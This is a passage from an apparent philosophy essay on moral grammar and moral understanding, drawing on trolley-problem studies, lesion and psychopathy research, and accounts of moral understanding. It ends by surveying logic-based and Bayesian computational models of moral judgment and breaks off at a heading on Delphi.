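Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) argued that the judgments in the bundle do not always occur together outside playground examples. They surveyed adults online about acts that cause obvious harm, and many people's verdicts depended on time or authority. Many who condemned an officer's whipping of a drunken sailor on a modern ship accepted it on a ship three hundred years ago, when it was legal and usual. Respondents were also more willing to accept the abuse of military trainees if the authorities had not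 forbidden it.

There are also exceptions in the other direction. Nichols found that people treat harmless but disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting into one's glass at dinner before drinking, much as they treat moral wrongs.

Turiel's defenders can reply that people who accept the historical whipping don't regard it as unjust, perhaps because the sailor knew the rules when he signed on. The case would then not be a counterexample, because the theory concerns unjust harm. The reply is plausible for the sailor, but it makes the theory harder to test, since a researcher would have to establish what each person considers unjust before predicting anything. The criticism also concerns adults, so it doesn't affect the children's answers. However, the criticism does weaken Dwyer's argument, because if the distinction is a loose cluster of tendencies with many exceptions, there is less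 precise knowledge for an innate principle to explain.

### Means and side effects before school

The most relevant question for Mikhail's theory is whether small children treat harm used as a means differently from harm as a side effect. Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian (2010) gave simplified trolley stories to 207 preschoolers. Most three- to five-year-olds approved of hurting one person to save five when nobody had to touch the victim, and approval fell when someone had to push him. The researchers attributed the difference to physical contact, which Mikhail's rules treat as only one element of battery.

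Nina Powell and colleagues (2012) tested contact, action and intention separately in children aged five to eight. They found that participants of every age judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a foreseen side effect. Sydney Levine and Alan Leslie have since reported that preschoolers also draw this distinction.

These are the developmental findings that best support the hypothesis, and they limit how much schooling or reading could have contributed to the children's judgments. But a five-year-old could have picked up the distinction from what adults scold children for. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often the children had seen adults react differently to the two kinds of harm.

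### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex lies behind the forehead, low and near the midline, and helps bring emotion into decisions. People who injure it as adults usually keep their intelligence and knowledge of social norms, but show little empathy, embarrassment or guilt.

Michael Koenigs and colleagues (2007) compared six such patients with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 with no brain damage. All of them judged 50 scenarios. The groups did not differ on scenarios without a moral question, on "impersonal" moral dilemmas such as whether to turn a trolley, or on cases with an easy answer, such as whether to kill a newborn because one does not want it. But the six patients were considerably more likely to approve of the repugnant act in "personal" dilemmas, where it would save a larger number of lives. In one of these, a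 crying baby must be smothered so that enemy soldiers won't find and kill everyone in hiding.

Hauser was a co-author, so independent confirmation is valuable. Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues reported a similar pattern in seven Italian patients the same year.

The result suggests that emotion contributes to some verdicts, as Greene holds, and that many others stay the same without the missing emotional responses. It is less informative about rules, because a yes-or-no answer cannot show whether the patients recognised the smothering as intentional homicide but gave that fact less weight, or never classified it at all. In a 2010 study of nine patients, Liane Young and colleagues found the patients unusually lenient towards people who tried to harm someone and failed. The patients judged successful attempts much as others did, so they could evidently recognise a bad intention, but it affected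 their judgements less when no harm resulted.

None of this evidence isolates a moral faculty. Linguists can point to people who lose much of their grammar after a stroke but still reason well about other things. By contrast, patients with ventromedial damage also make poor choices about money and plans, so their moral judgments may have changed because a general system for valuing options is impaired.

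Injuries in infancy bear more directly on development. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. Unlike most people injured later, they reasoned about moral problems as young children do, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. This fits Prinz's view that children need emotions to acquire morality. But the study described only two people, and the test measured the reasons they gave, which may not be the operative principles behind their verdicts.

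### People with psychopathic traits

Psychopathy combines shallow emotion and a lack of remorse with persistent antisocial behaviour. Prinz recounts that the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wrote in 1941 that psychopaths use moral language without understanding it. If concern for others produces moral verdicts, psychopaths' verdicts should be abnormal.

James Blair tested this in 1995 by giving Turiel's task to ten psychopathic and ten other inmates. The psychopaths failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Blair attributed the failure to a missing "violence inhibition mechanism", which normally makes an attacker stop when the victim shows distress. Prinz considers the mechanism speculative, since another person's scream may upset us simply because it warns of danger.

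The psychopaths' answers fit Blair's account poorly. They treated breaches of custom as seriously as moral wrongs, claiming that even permission would not make such breaches acceptable. Blair suspected that inmates who hoped for release wanted to seem respectful of all rules. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive by telling 109 offenders how many of the listed acts most people consider wrong regardless of the rules, then asking them to identify those acts. The offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

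Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010) compared how 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record judged moral dilemmas. All three groups judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones, and the psychopaths' pattern of verdicts did not differ significantly from the others'. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. It is a separate philosophical question whether giving correct verdicts without caring amounts to understanding morality.

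The conclusion rests on finding no difference between groups of 14 and 35 people, and a comparison that small has a good chance of detecting only a large difference, of roughly nine tenths of a standard deviation. In contrast, Koenigs and colleagues found in 2012 that psychopathic prisoners were more willing than others to approve of some sacrifices. The evidence supports the modest claim that many people with severe psychopathic traits can judge acts much as others do. It does not show where that ability comes from, because psychopaths grow up hearing the same praise and blame as everyone else.

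### Autistic people's judgments

Many autistic people find it hard to work out what others believe or intend, and building an act tree in Mikhail's model requires that information. Joseph Moran and colleagues (2011) compared 13 autistic adults with 13 non-autistic adults. In one story, a woman puts powder in a friend's coffee. Depending on the version, she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and the friend dies or is unharmed. The autistic participants passed a standard test of understanding false beliefs, but they judged accidental harm more harshly than the others did and hardly distinguished it from a failed attempt to kill.

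So the autistic participants could work out what the woman believed, but gave her belief less weight against the outcome. Perhaps they worked it out by slow, deliberate reasoning, and judged the act quickly without using it. Each group had only 13 people, and autistic people vary greatly, so the finding should not be read as a description of autistic people in general.

Other moral distinctions seem not to need this ability. Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children, including those who fail tests of false belief, distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. Alan Leslie, Ron Mallon and Jennifer DiCorcia (2006) told autistic children a story in which one child eats her own biscuit and another child cries about it. The autistic children did not condemn the eater, so they took account of whether the crying child had a legitimate complaint rather than calling an act bad whenever somebody cried.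 This requires some notion of who is entitled to what.

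## How philosophers separate moral understanding from following rules

Psychopathic offenders seem to judge many acts much as other people do, but they may not understand why those acts are wrong. Whether they do depends on what moral understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that. To illustrate the disagreement, suppose Rosa finds a wallet on a bus, with £80 and an address in it, and returns it to its owner.

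### Four descriptions of a returned wallet

Rosa's behaviour *fits the rule* that people should return lost property. It would fit just as well if she only wanted a reward, or feared that a camera on the bus had filmed her.

The rule *guides* her if it is part of what produces her behaviour. She need not be able to state it, or even be aware of it.

A person *knows that an act is right* if she believes it is right, the belief is true, and she has good grounds for it. Those grounds could be someone else's word, such as that of a grandmother with excellent judgment.

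She *understands why it is right* if she also grasps what makes it right, for example that the money still belongs to someone who needs it and never chose to give it up.

Following a moral rule and understanding morality can occur separately. A small child may follow the rule "Give back what you find" without having any view about right and wrong. An adult may fully understand why she should return a wallet and still keep it.

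In 1785, Immanuel Kant drew a related contrast between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper acts only in accordance with duty, as Rosa would if she returned the wallet just for the reward. Kant also denied moral worth, the credit an agent earns by doing the right thing for the right reasons, to people who help others simply because they enjoy it. To act from duty, Rosa must return the wallet because she recognises that she ought to. An unconscious rule could guide her without that recognition. Even knowing that the act is right may not be enough. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* points out that, on Kant's view, someone who acts simply because others told her to is not acting from duty.

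### What makes it one rule rather than another

Suppose Rosa has found four wallets in her life, none holding more than £300, and returned them all. Her record fits two rules equally well: "return every lost wallet" and "return a lost wallet if it holds less than £500, and otherwise keep it". What makes it true that she has been following one rule and not the other?

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines an operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her past sums fit both operations. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125, but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant quus and should now say 5.

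Kripke's sceptic raises a different problem from the one facing Nichols's young learner, who has to work out from a few scoldings which rule adults have in mind. The sceptic allows unlimited evidence about a person, including everything that has ever gone through her mind, and argues that it still contains no fact about which rule she meant.

Rosa might say that she once told herself to return *every* wallet. The sceptic will ask what makes it true that "every" meant every wallet and not every wallet under £500, and will ask the same about any further words she offers. A more promising answer is that her rule consists in what she is disposed to do. If she would return a wallet with £600 in it, she was never following the £500 rule. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Rosa pocketed a wallet when she was exhausted and short of money, most of us would say that she had broken her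 rule. If her rule were simply what she is disposed to do, it would include an exception for those circumstances.

Mikhail's theory depends on this point because it separates moral competence from performance. A theorist who attributes an answer to performance assumes that there is a fact about which rule the person follows, apart from what she says on a given occasion. Kripke remarked that his argument about rule-following, if sound, would force linguists to reconsider the idea of competence.

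On the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, no fact about Rosa considered alone settles which rule she follows, but her neighbours can properly say that she follows a particular rule as long as her responses agree with theirs. This would be awkward for a theory that places the rules inside each person's head. Chomsky replied in 1986 that crediting someone with a rule is an ordinary scientific hypothesis about how her mind works. The evidence never proves such a hypothesis, but that is true of every science. For instance, a mind with the £500 rule would have to compare the sum in the wallet with a threshold, while a mind with the simpler rule would not.

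W. V. Quine objected to this use of "rule" in 1970. He held that a rule guides a person's behaviour only if she knows it and can state it, and that otherwise her behaviour merely fits it. Two sets of rules can sort every sentence the same way, and he doubted that it meant anything to say that speakers unconsciously follow one set rather than the other. Chomsky's reply seems good enough, provided that researchers can find evidence beyond the verdicts. It establishes that there is a fact about which computation causes Rosa's verdicts, which is all a psychological theory needs. It does not show that she ought to follow that computation, or settle whether she understands anything.

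### Six abilities

Alison Hills gives the most demanding current account of moral understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She argues that a person who understands why something is so must grasp the reason for it, and she treats this grasp as a set of abilities. Sliwa (2017) quotes her list of these abilities before criticising it in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. In the table, the moral claim is that keeping the wallet would be wrong, and the reason is that it belongs to someone who wants it back.

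| What the person must be able to do | Rosa's case |
| --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation of the claim | She follows a friend who explains that finding money does not make it hers |
| Explain the claim in her own words | She can tell her son why they are going back to the bus station |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told that the owner wants the wallet back, she concludes that keeping it would be wrong |
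| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Told that a bank has paid a stranger's wages into her account, she concludes that she may not spend them |
| Given the claim, supply the right reason | Told only that keeping the wallet would be wrong, she works out why |
| Given a similar claim, supply the right reason for it | Told only that spending the wages would be wrong, she works out why |

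Hills thinks each ability is necessary and suspects all six together are sufficient. She adds that the claim must be true and the reason must be the real one. Someone who explains fluently, in case after case, that people should return found money because it brings bad luck does not understand why Rosa should return the wallet.

Hills supports her account with an example about testimony, which in philosophy means learning something by being told it. Mary, who has thought hard about vegetarianism, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel, and Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong, but she has no idea what to conclude about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions. Hills infers that knowing why and understanding why are different states, and that people can pass on knowledge through testimony far more easily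 than understanding.

Her account explains why people might want understanding even when they already have reliable advice. With only her grandmother's word, Rosa would not know what to do if she found a coin on the pavement, or a wallet whose owner had died. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* lists other benefits that philosophers have claimed for moral understanding, such as helping people justify themselves to others and develop virtue. In a later survey, *Moral Testimony* (2013), Hills discusses several explanations of why trusting others on moral matters seems odd. One is that people should reach moral judgments through their own understanding. Another is that the habit of trusting others damages a person's character.

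### Understanding as knowing right from wrong

Sliwa argues that Hills conflates what it takes to understand a particular matter, such as why spanking children is wrong, with what it takes to have the general capacity for moral understanding. Someone misled about the facts may have that capacity even while she gets a particular case wrong.

Sliwa holds that understanding why a particular act is wrong is simply having enough knowledge of why it is wrong. On her view, Eleanor and Mary are in the same kind of mental state, but Eleanor knows less. Sliwa measures the difference by the possibilities each can tell apart. Mary can distinguish many ways a farm might be cruel, from cramped stalls to the separation of mothers from their young, and knows which of them occur, while Eleanor knows only that the animals suffer somehow. Sliwa compares them to a doctor and a layman who both hear that a friend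 died of small cell carcinoma. The doctor learns more because she can rule out other forms of lung cancer that the layman has never heard of.

How much someone must know to count as understanding depends on the context, just as a drawer full of air can count as empty but a vacuum chamber full of air cannot. Eleanor does not understand when compared with Mary, but she might when compared with people who had never thought about farms. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, also treats moral understanding as a kind of knowledge, and denies that a separate psychological state of grasping must accompany that knowledge.

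Hills argues that understanding does not require knowledge. In her example, a school hands out history books full of errors, and one student happens to get the only accurate copy. She reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the student was too lucky to know why Stalin was evil, but understands why, because she reasoned well from a true belief. Sliwa replies with a case in which someone looks at a box shaped like an apple and believes there is an apple in front of her. By chance, a real apple is hidden inside. She has used her eyes properly and her belief is true, but she does not see an apple. In the same way, the student reasoned well but did not gain the understanding that good reasoning normally gives. Sliwa adds that it sounds contradictory to say "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil."

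Sliwa's argument about luck is the stronger one, but her account of Eleanor is harder to assess. It seems possible to learn many facts about farming and still not see how any of them makes eating meat wrong. Sliwa replies that agreeing to a sentence is not the same as knowing what it says. But if knowing the facts includes seeing how they support the verdict, then what she calls knowledge includes much of what Hills calls grasp, and their disagreement here may be mainly about terminology.

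Sliwa and Hills disagree more deeply about what capacity moral understanding requires. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest, caring and kind, and who does the right thing because she responds to what matters in each situation. When asked to explain herself, Julie shrugs and says that it's just the right thing to do, or perhaps that it would be unkind not to help. When a friend who is dreading a family reunion asks her for advice, Julie offers no principles, but she asks such good questions that the friend leaves knowing what to do. Sliwa thinks Julie clearly has deep moral understanding, although she has little by Hills's list of abilities.

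Sliwa also cites George Orwell's description of an execution in Burma. The condemned man stepped aside to avoid a puddle on his way to the gallows, and at that moment Orwell saw what was wrong with killing him. Orwell did not reach this insight by reasoning, and he need not have become better at reasoning afterwards.

Sliwa herself proposes that the capacity for moral understanding is the ability to acquire moral knowledge, whether by reasoning, perception, imagination, emotion or advice. *Idealization in Moral Understanding* notes that, on this view, a gut feeling of wrongness can count as an instance of moral understanding. But Sliwa holds that knowledge belongs to the person and not to some mechanism inside her, so she must have some first-personal access to what she knows, and it must be available to guide her actions. An unconscious rule about battery, of the kind moral grammar posits,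 would therefore not itself be moral knowledge, though the verdict it produced could be.

### Whether understanding requires feeling

Suppose Rosa has all six of Hills's abilities and knows in detail what losing £80 would mean to the wallet's owner, a pensioner. But she feels nothing at the thought of his distress, and would feel no guilt about keeping his money. On Howard's view in *Sentimentalism about Moral Understanding* (2018), Rosa lacks something in her understanding, not merely in her character, because a person who understands a moral reason also has a fitting feeling, one that the situation merits, such as concern for the owner.

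The view is a form of epistemic sentimentalism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism*, gives suitable emotional responses a central role in moral justification or understanding. Rationalists think that people can acquire moral knowledge by reasoning, without emotion. The choice between these views affects how we assess psychopathic offenders who judge acts correctly but do not care. A sentimentalist can say that they know which acts are wrong without understanding why, while on Hills's list they might understand fully.

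One difficulty for sentimentalists, who hold that moral understanding requires feeling, is that people can stop feeling concern for reasons unrelated to morality. A nurse at the end of a double shift, or a person with severe depression, may feel nothing for a pensioner who has lost his wallet and still see exactly why it should be returned. A sentimentalist could require only a tendency to feel concern in normal circumstances, which the nurse still has and a psychopath lacks. This makes the view more plausible, but it also allows someone to understand a particular case without feeling anything.

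Sliwa takes a middle position, treating feeling as one valuable route to moral understanding but not a requirement. She thinks a person with impaired emotional responses may compensate by reasoning well, and a poor reasoner may compensate by being emotionally attuned to what matters.

### Acting for the right reasons without naming them

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, because everyone has taught him that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. Nomy Arpaly argued in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck deserves moral credit anyway. She reads Huck as responding to Jim's humanity, which he has come to recognize by spending time with him, and Jim's humanity is what makes helping him right. In her view, an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. Julia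 Markovits defended a similar view in 2010. Neither view requires the agent to believe that the act is right or to be able to explain why it is.

Readers of the novel disagree about whether this is what goes on in Huck's mind, but the wallet example can make the same point. Suppose Rosa comes from a family of thieves and believes that only fools return money. She opens the wallet, sees the pensioner's bus pass and shopping list, and finds that she cannot keep it. For Arpaly and Markovits, her act has moral worth if the owner's need and his claim to the money moved her. On Sliwa's (2016) account in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, it has none, because a morally worthy act must come from both a concern to do what is right and the knowledge that the act is right. Rosa lacks that knowledge and believes the opposite.

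In *Stupid Goodness*, Cullity gives everyday examples of people responding to reasons they cannot state. Most of us recognise faces far better than we can describe them. Some people know what to say to rescue an awkward conversation, but not why it will work. The painter J. M. W. Turner, who was famously inarticulate about his work, made thousands of corrections to his pictures, each for the sake of the whole. A young child who learns that one act of spiteful damage is wrong may recognise another before she has a word for what they have in common.

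A critic can object that reacting to something that happens to be a reason, as a moth reacts to light, is less than responding to it *as* a reason. Cullity begins his answer with the clearest case, in which a person consciously represents a fact, believes that it is a reason to do something, and does it because of those two states, not by accident. He then loosens the requirements of conscious representation and explicit belief, so that sensitivity to the fact can be enough, but he still requires that the guidance be no accident. It is hard to decide how far to loosen them, because if mere sensitivity were enough, any rule that reliably guided behaviour would count as a response to reasons, and a moth would have reasons for approaching a lamp.

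Moral worth also demands less than understanding does in one respect, because it belongs to a single act. Rosa would deserve credit for returning the pensioner's wallet even if she might have kept a rich man's. But if she understood why she should return the pensioner's, we would expect her to see that the rich man owns his money too.

### Whether rules could capture moral knowledge

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell denied that everything someone like Rosa knows about lost property could be written out as rules. He argued that however carefully a person's idea of how to live was turned into a code, cases would come up in which applying the code mechanically would strike that person as wrong. On his view, a kind person is sensitive to what situations call for, and a code is at best a rough record of that sensitivity. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein to answer the suspicion that conduct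 cannot be consistent without a formula behind it. Even someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 relies in the end on finding certain steps natural that other people also find natural. A formula cannot replace this, because the person would have to apply the formula too.

Jonathan Dancy reached a similar conclusion, known as particularism, by considering how reasons work. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but Dancy says it is no reason at all if it turns out that he stole the book from a library. Similarly, the fact that the man dropped the wallet is no reason for Rosa to return it to him if he had just picked it from somebody's pocket. Dancy thinks the moral significance of any feature can change in this way, depending on what else is true, so no list that gives features fixed moral weights could be correct.

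A defender of moral grammar can answer that Mikhail's rules already allow for exceptions through defences such as consent. Similarly, a rule that Rosa should return the wallet to its *rightful owner* deals with the case of the pickpocket. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have pointed out that reasons could vary with context in a regular way that principles could describe. Dancy can reply that the list of exceptions never ends, but his examples show only that simple rules have exceptions.

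Another answer adds to Mikhail's argument from people's ability to judge new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that if nothing united right acts, nobody could learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples. This is a good argument that moral competence follows some pattern, but a weaker one for a grammar, because the pattern could consist of a vast number of similarities between cases, with no compact set of principles behind them.

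The defender can also reply that McDowell and Dancy describe what a good person knows, whereas a moral grammar is supposed to explain what people in fact judge. People's judgments might follow rules exactly and therefore be wrong in cases where a wise person would see that the rule does not apply. This reply protects the psychological theory, but if McDowell is right about moral knowledge, a person who had the whole grammar and nothing else would lack what a good person knows.

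### Verdicts that people cannot justify

The principles of a moral grammar are tacit, but Hills holds that moral understanding requires being able to explain why an act is right or wrong. Most participants in the website studies could not justify judging one act wrong and the other permissible. Either they did not understand why the acts differed morally, or a person can understand this without being able to explain it.

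Hills's account of moral understanding conflicts only partly with the idea of a moral grammar. Of the six abilities she lists, three involve producing an explanation and one involves following someone else's. The other two involve reaching a verdict from the facts, in the original case and in similar ones, which is what a moral grammar is meant to make possible. A participant who condemns pushing the man in Footbridge, and would also condemn it in a version with a truck and a balcony, may have these two abilities and lack the other four. Hills could dispute this by saying that a person draws a conclusion from a reason only if they are aware of the reason.

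Both options also have trouble meeting Hills's condition that the reason be the real one. At best, the experiments show that people condemn Footbridge because they are sensitive to the difference between means and side effects, not that the act is wrong because of that difference. Peter Singer, whom Montemayor quotes in *Moral Innatism and Legal Theory*, thinks that avoiding moral scepticism requires separating the judgments we owe to our evolutionary and cultural history from those that have a rational basis. If the principle of double effect came only from that history, a participant who recited it perfectly would understand why people condemn Footbridge but not why it is wrong. Anyone who tests moral understanding therefore needs to know the right answers, which surveys of people's judgments cannot supply. This hardly matters for lost wallets, but it matters a great deal for trolley cases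 because philosophers still disagree about the answers.

Suppose first that Hills is right and these participants lack understanding. This is a mild criticism. Many people can divide by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying, without knowing why this works, and the participants can understand cases about lost wallets without understanding cases about runaway trolleys. If Hills is right, no number of correct verdicts is enough to show understanding, so a tester has to ask for explanations. She has to ask about unfamiliar cases, because people can memorize explanations, and compare what they say with what they judge, because people also invent explanations. Someone who says that keeping a lost wallet would be stealing, but who would spend someone else's wages that the bank sent her by mistake, has not given the reason that guides her. The tester also cannot use the average person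 as the standard for a pass, since the average person fails on Footbridge.

If understanding does not require articulation, a shrug is no evidence against Julie, and the tester needs some other way to tell her from a person who has merely absorbed a rule. The tester can vary the story. Julie's verdict should change if the owner has thrown the wallet away, but not if the wallet is brown instead of black. A sufficiently detailed unconscious rule would produce the same answers, however, so this test alone cannot separate understanding from rule-following. Sliwa's condition of first-personal access offers a further test. If Julie has access to the reason, it should affect not only her verdicts but also what she notices, what she asks before making up her mind, and what she would do to put things right if the wallet had already been emptied. The tester could also offer her several explanations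 and see which she recognises as hers, although hearing a good explanation may give her a reason she did not have before.

Other accounts would require further tests. For Howard's, one would have to find out what Julie feels, which her verdicts and explanations alone cannot establish. A test of moral worth, as Arpaly and Markovits conceive it, would have to identify what moved her to act, and she might be wrong about that herself.

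Julie is a persuasive example partly because she can say that it would be unkind not to help. That explanation is short but correct, and in everyday cases there may be little to add. If she could not indicate even that much, and had only a strong sense that one of two acts was wrong, we would naturally say that she knew it was wrong but did not understand why. People who attribute their verdict on Footbridge to a gut feeling seem to be in this position. If so, understanding requires some awareness of the reason, though much less eloquence than Hills demands. A person need not put this awareness into words. Cullity notes that aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can leave people able to recognise reasons and act on them but unable to describe them. A person with aphasia who shook her head at the open wallet, then pointed to the owner's photograph, would have given her reason.

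## Systems built to make moral judgments

To acquire a moral grammar, a computer would need a way to turn raw input, such as text or video, into a structural description of an act. It would also need rules, or an inductive bias that helps it find them, and unless programmers wrote every rule, it would need examples to learn from. It would then have to extend its verdicts to new acts. Researchers have built systems with some of these abilities, but people have had to supply the rest.

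### Double effect in formal logic

The most direct method is to write the rules down. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, expressed the principle of double effect in a logic with symbols for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. A theorem prover, which is a program that derives conclusions from premises, then applied it to two trolley cases. An act passes if it meets four conditions:

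- No other rule forbids it.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one good effect and none of the bad ones.
- No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They also describe a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. They left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

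To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the harm, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the version of Footbridge it was given, an agent can save two people by pushing a third in front of the trolley. Without the premises about the third person, nothing stops the trolley and the two die, so the harm is a means. In its version of Bystander, throwing the switch saves the two whether or not anyone is on the side track, so the harm is not a means. The program permits throwing the switch and rejects the push.

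This test avoids the problem of closeness because it removes the victim, not just the injury. The man on the looped track would count as a means under this test, as he would under Quinn's test of whether the agent's plan depends on involving the victim.

The program's test for whether a harm is a means to a benefit can fail when the same person experiences both. Suppose a drug makes a patient sick on Monday and cures her by Friday. If the program deletes every premise about the patient, it can no longer derive her cure, so it would classify her sickness as a means to the cure and reject the treatment. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is less intuitive when two events involve the same object, and they offer it only as a first attempt.

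Before the program could start, the researchers also had to describe the two cases in 39 and 38 logical formulas, which specified where everyone stood and how the trolley moved. They counted a death as −1 and everything else as 0, and required the net benefit to exceed 0.5. They gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, and the program derived the agent's intention from that obligation. The program therefore never had to infer anyone's intention from a story, which is the step that Fitzpatrick says Mikhail leaves unexplained.

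Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest using their program to check other machines. They imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. If one car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, only the other acts permissibly, although an observer would see no difference. The checker therefore needs access to a machine's intentions. If nobody can inspect the machine's internal workings, the checker would have to rely on the machine's own report of what it intends.

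*Strength Factors* (2017) later extended the logic to represent uncertainty. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) reports that researchers have used the logic to model several versions of double effect, as well as virtue ethics and giving in to temptation. Turning an ordinary story into formulas is a separate problem.

### Inferring intentions from a plan

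*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that infers an agent's intentions instead of taking them as input. The researchers draw each decision as an influence diagram, which shows the agent's options, what each option would cause, and how much each outcome matters to her. The model finds her best plan, then deletes outcomes from the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. It classifies an outcome as intended if deleting it changes the plan, and as a side effect otherwise.

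In the Bystander case, the model assigns a value of 5 to saving five people and −1 to the death of one. If the model leaves out the death, the person at the switch would still throw it, so she did not intend the death. Throwing the switch takes a little effort, so if the model leaves out the five, she would not throw it, which means she intended to save them. On the looped track, she needs the trolley to hit the man, so she intends the collision but not his death.

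The model evaluates whole plans, which matters in a case the researchers invented. A trolley is heading towards one person on the main track, and throwing a switch would send it towards five people on a side track. A second switch further along can then send it onto an empty track. If the agent throws the first switch, the model infers that the agent also intends to throw the second and save everyone.

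An observer usually doesn't know what an agent wants, so the model begins with a range of possible agents. Most of them value other people's lives, a few want people dead, and some follow a norm of putting loved ones first. It then applies Bayes' rule to the act it observes. Each possible explanation of the act combines an intention, a set of desires and a norm, and the model scores the explanation by multiplying three probabilities:

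Score = P(desires and norm) × P(intention, given those desires and that norm) × P(act, given that intention)

The probability of an explanation is its score divided by the total of all the scores. If a man turns a trolley away from one stranger and onto two others, he may well have wanted to kill the two. If the person he saved was his brother, love for his brother is a better explanation.

The probability that someone will judge the act permissible depends on two quantities. One is p, the probability that the agent intended harm, and the other is d, the number of lives saved minus the number lost:

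Permissibility = 0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(7(p − 0.3))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3d))

Suppose the agent saves five people and one dies, so d is 4. If p is 10%, the model gives an 80% chance that an observer will permit the act. If p is 60%, the chance falls to 24%, although the same number of people live and die.

Unlike Mikhail's rules, the model can therefore produce small differences in judgment like those Cushman and colleagues measured, and it also lets a large enough benefit partly make up for an intention to harm.

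The researchers tested the model on 100 people recruited online, who judged 11 arrangements of one, two or five strangers and the agent's brother. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average answers, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The model had five adjustable settings, one of which made a brother count for as much as 30 strangers to an agent who favours loved ones. A version with only three settings reached 0.95. The fit is impressive, but all 11 arrangements involve the same switch and the same two tracks, so it gives little evidence of how well the model would predict judgments of promises or theft.

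The researchers drew the influence diagrams themselves, so they supplied much of the structural description to the model. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) started with moving visual scenes, which are closer to raw input. Their model infers what part an agent's action played in causing the outcome and what the action reveals about the agent's mind, and it derives a moral judgment from both. They tested its predictions in three experiments. The model's inferences from scenes are similar to what Mikhail's conversion rules are supposed to do for text, though neither model explains how a reader gets from a paragraph to a diagram.

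### Learning how much other people count

The 2015 model includes a norm of favouring loved ones but doesn't explain how anyone acquires it. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, proposed an answer that they present as a response to the poverty of the stimulus. In their model, a person values an outcome by adding up her own welfare and other people's:

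Value = (1 − g) × own welfare + g × the sum of (a × welfare) over everyone else

The number g is how much she cares about others overall, and a is the weight she gives to a particular person. She does not need to learn a separate weight for everyone she meets, because each weight depends mainly on which of six principles cover that person. The principles concern oneself, relatives, members of one's group, all people, those who return one's favours, and members of a wider cooperative community.

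Suppose Ana puts 60% of her weight on herself, 30% on relatives and 10% on all people, so g is 0.4. Her cousin counts both as a relative and as a person, and so gets a weight of 0.4, while a stranger gets 0.1. Ana can give up 2 units of welfare to give someone else 10. If that person is her cousin, the value of helping is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4, so she will probably help. If it is a stranger, the value is −0.8, so she probably won't.

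A learner who watches Ana can infer Ana's weights from her choices. The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so what she learns about one member helps her predict the others. In the simulations, a learner observed up to 2,000 choices in a society of 20 artificial people, divided into two groups. Most of these choices came from her relatives and members of her own group. She quickly learned the weights of people close to her but remained unsure about the other group.

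She then sets her own weights, trying both to match the people she values and to keep her principles consistent with her feelings about particular individuals. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate the second aim with Huckleberry Finn, whose attachment to Jim conflicts with the values he grew up with. In one set of simulations, a quarter of each generation became attached to a random person, and principles that cover everyone outweighed loyalty to family and group after three generations. When people instead became attached to those they met most often, the change took about ten generations. It did not happen when the researchers removed the drive for consistency.

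These results come from artificial societies, so they show that such a mechanism could work but do not establish that children use it. The learner also begins with the six principles and already knows who is related to whom. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues say that sensitivity to the principles could be innate or learned, so their work does not settle the dispute about innateness.

They compare learning the weights to setting parameters in language. But the weights can take any value within a range, so unlike Dwyer's proposal, the model does not predict a fixed list of possible moralities. Because the model adds up welfare regardless of how it comes about, it would also treat Bystander and Footbridge alike. Its creators suggest adding rules about acts and intentions, like those Nichols and his colleagues study.

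### Delphi

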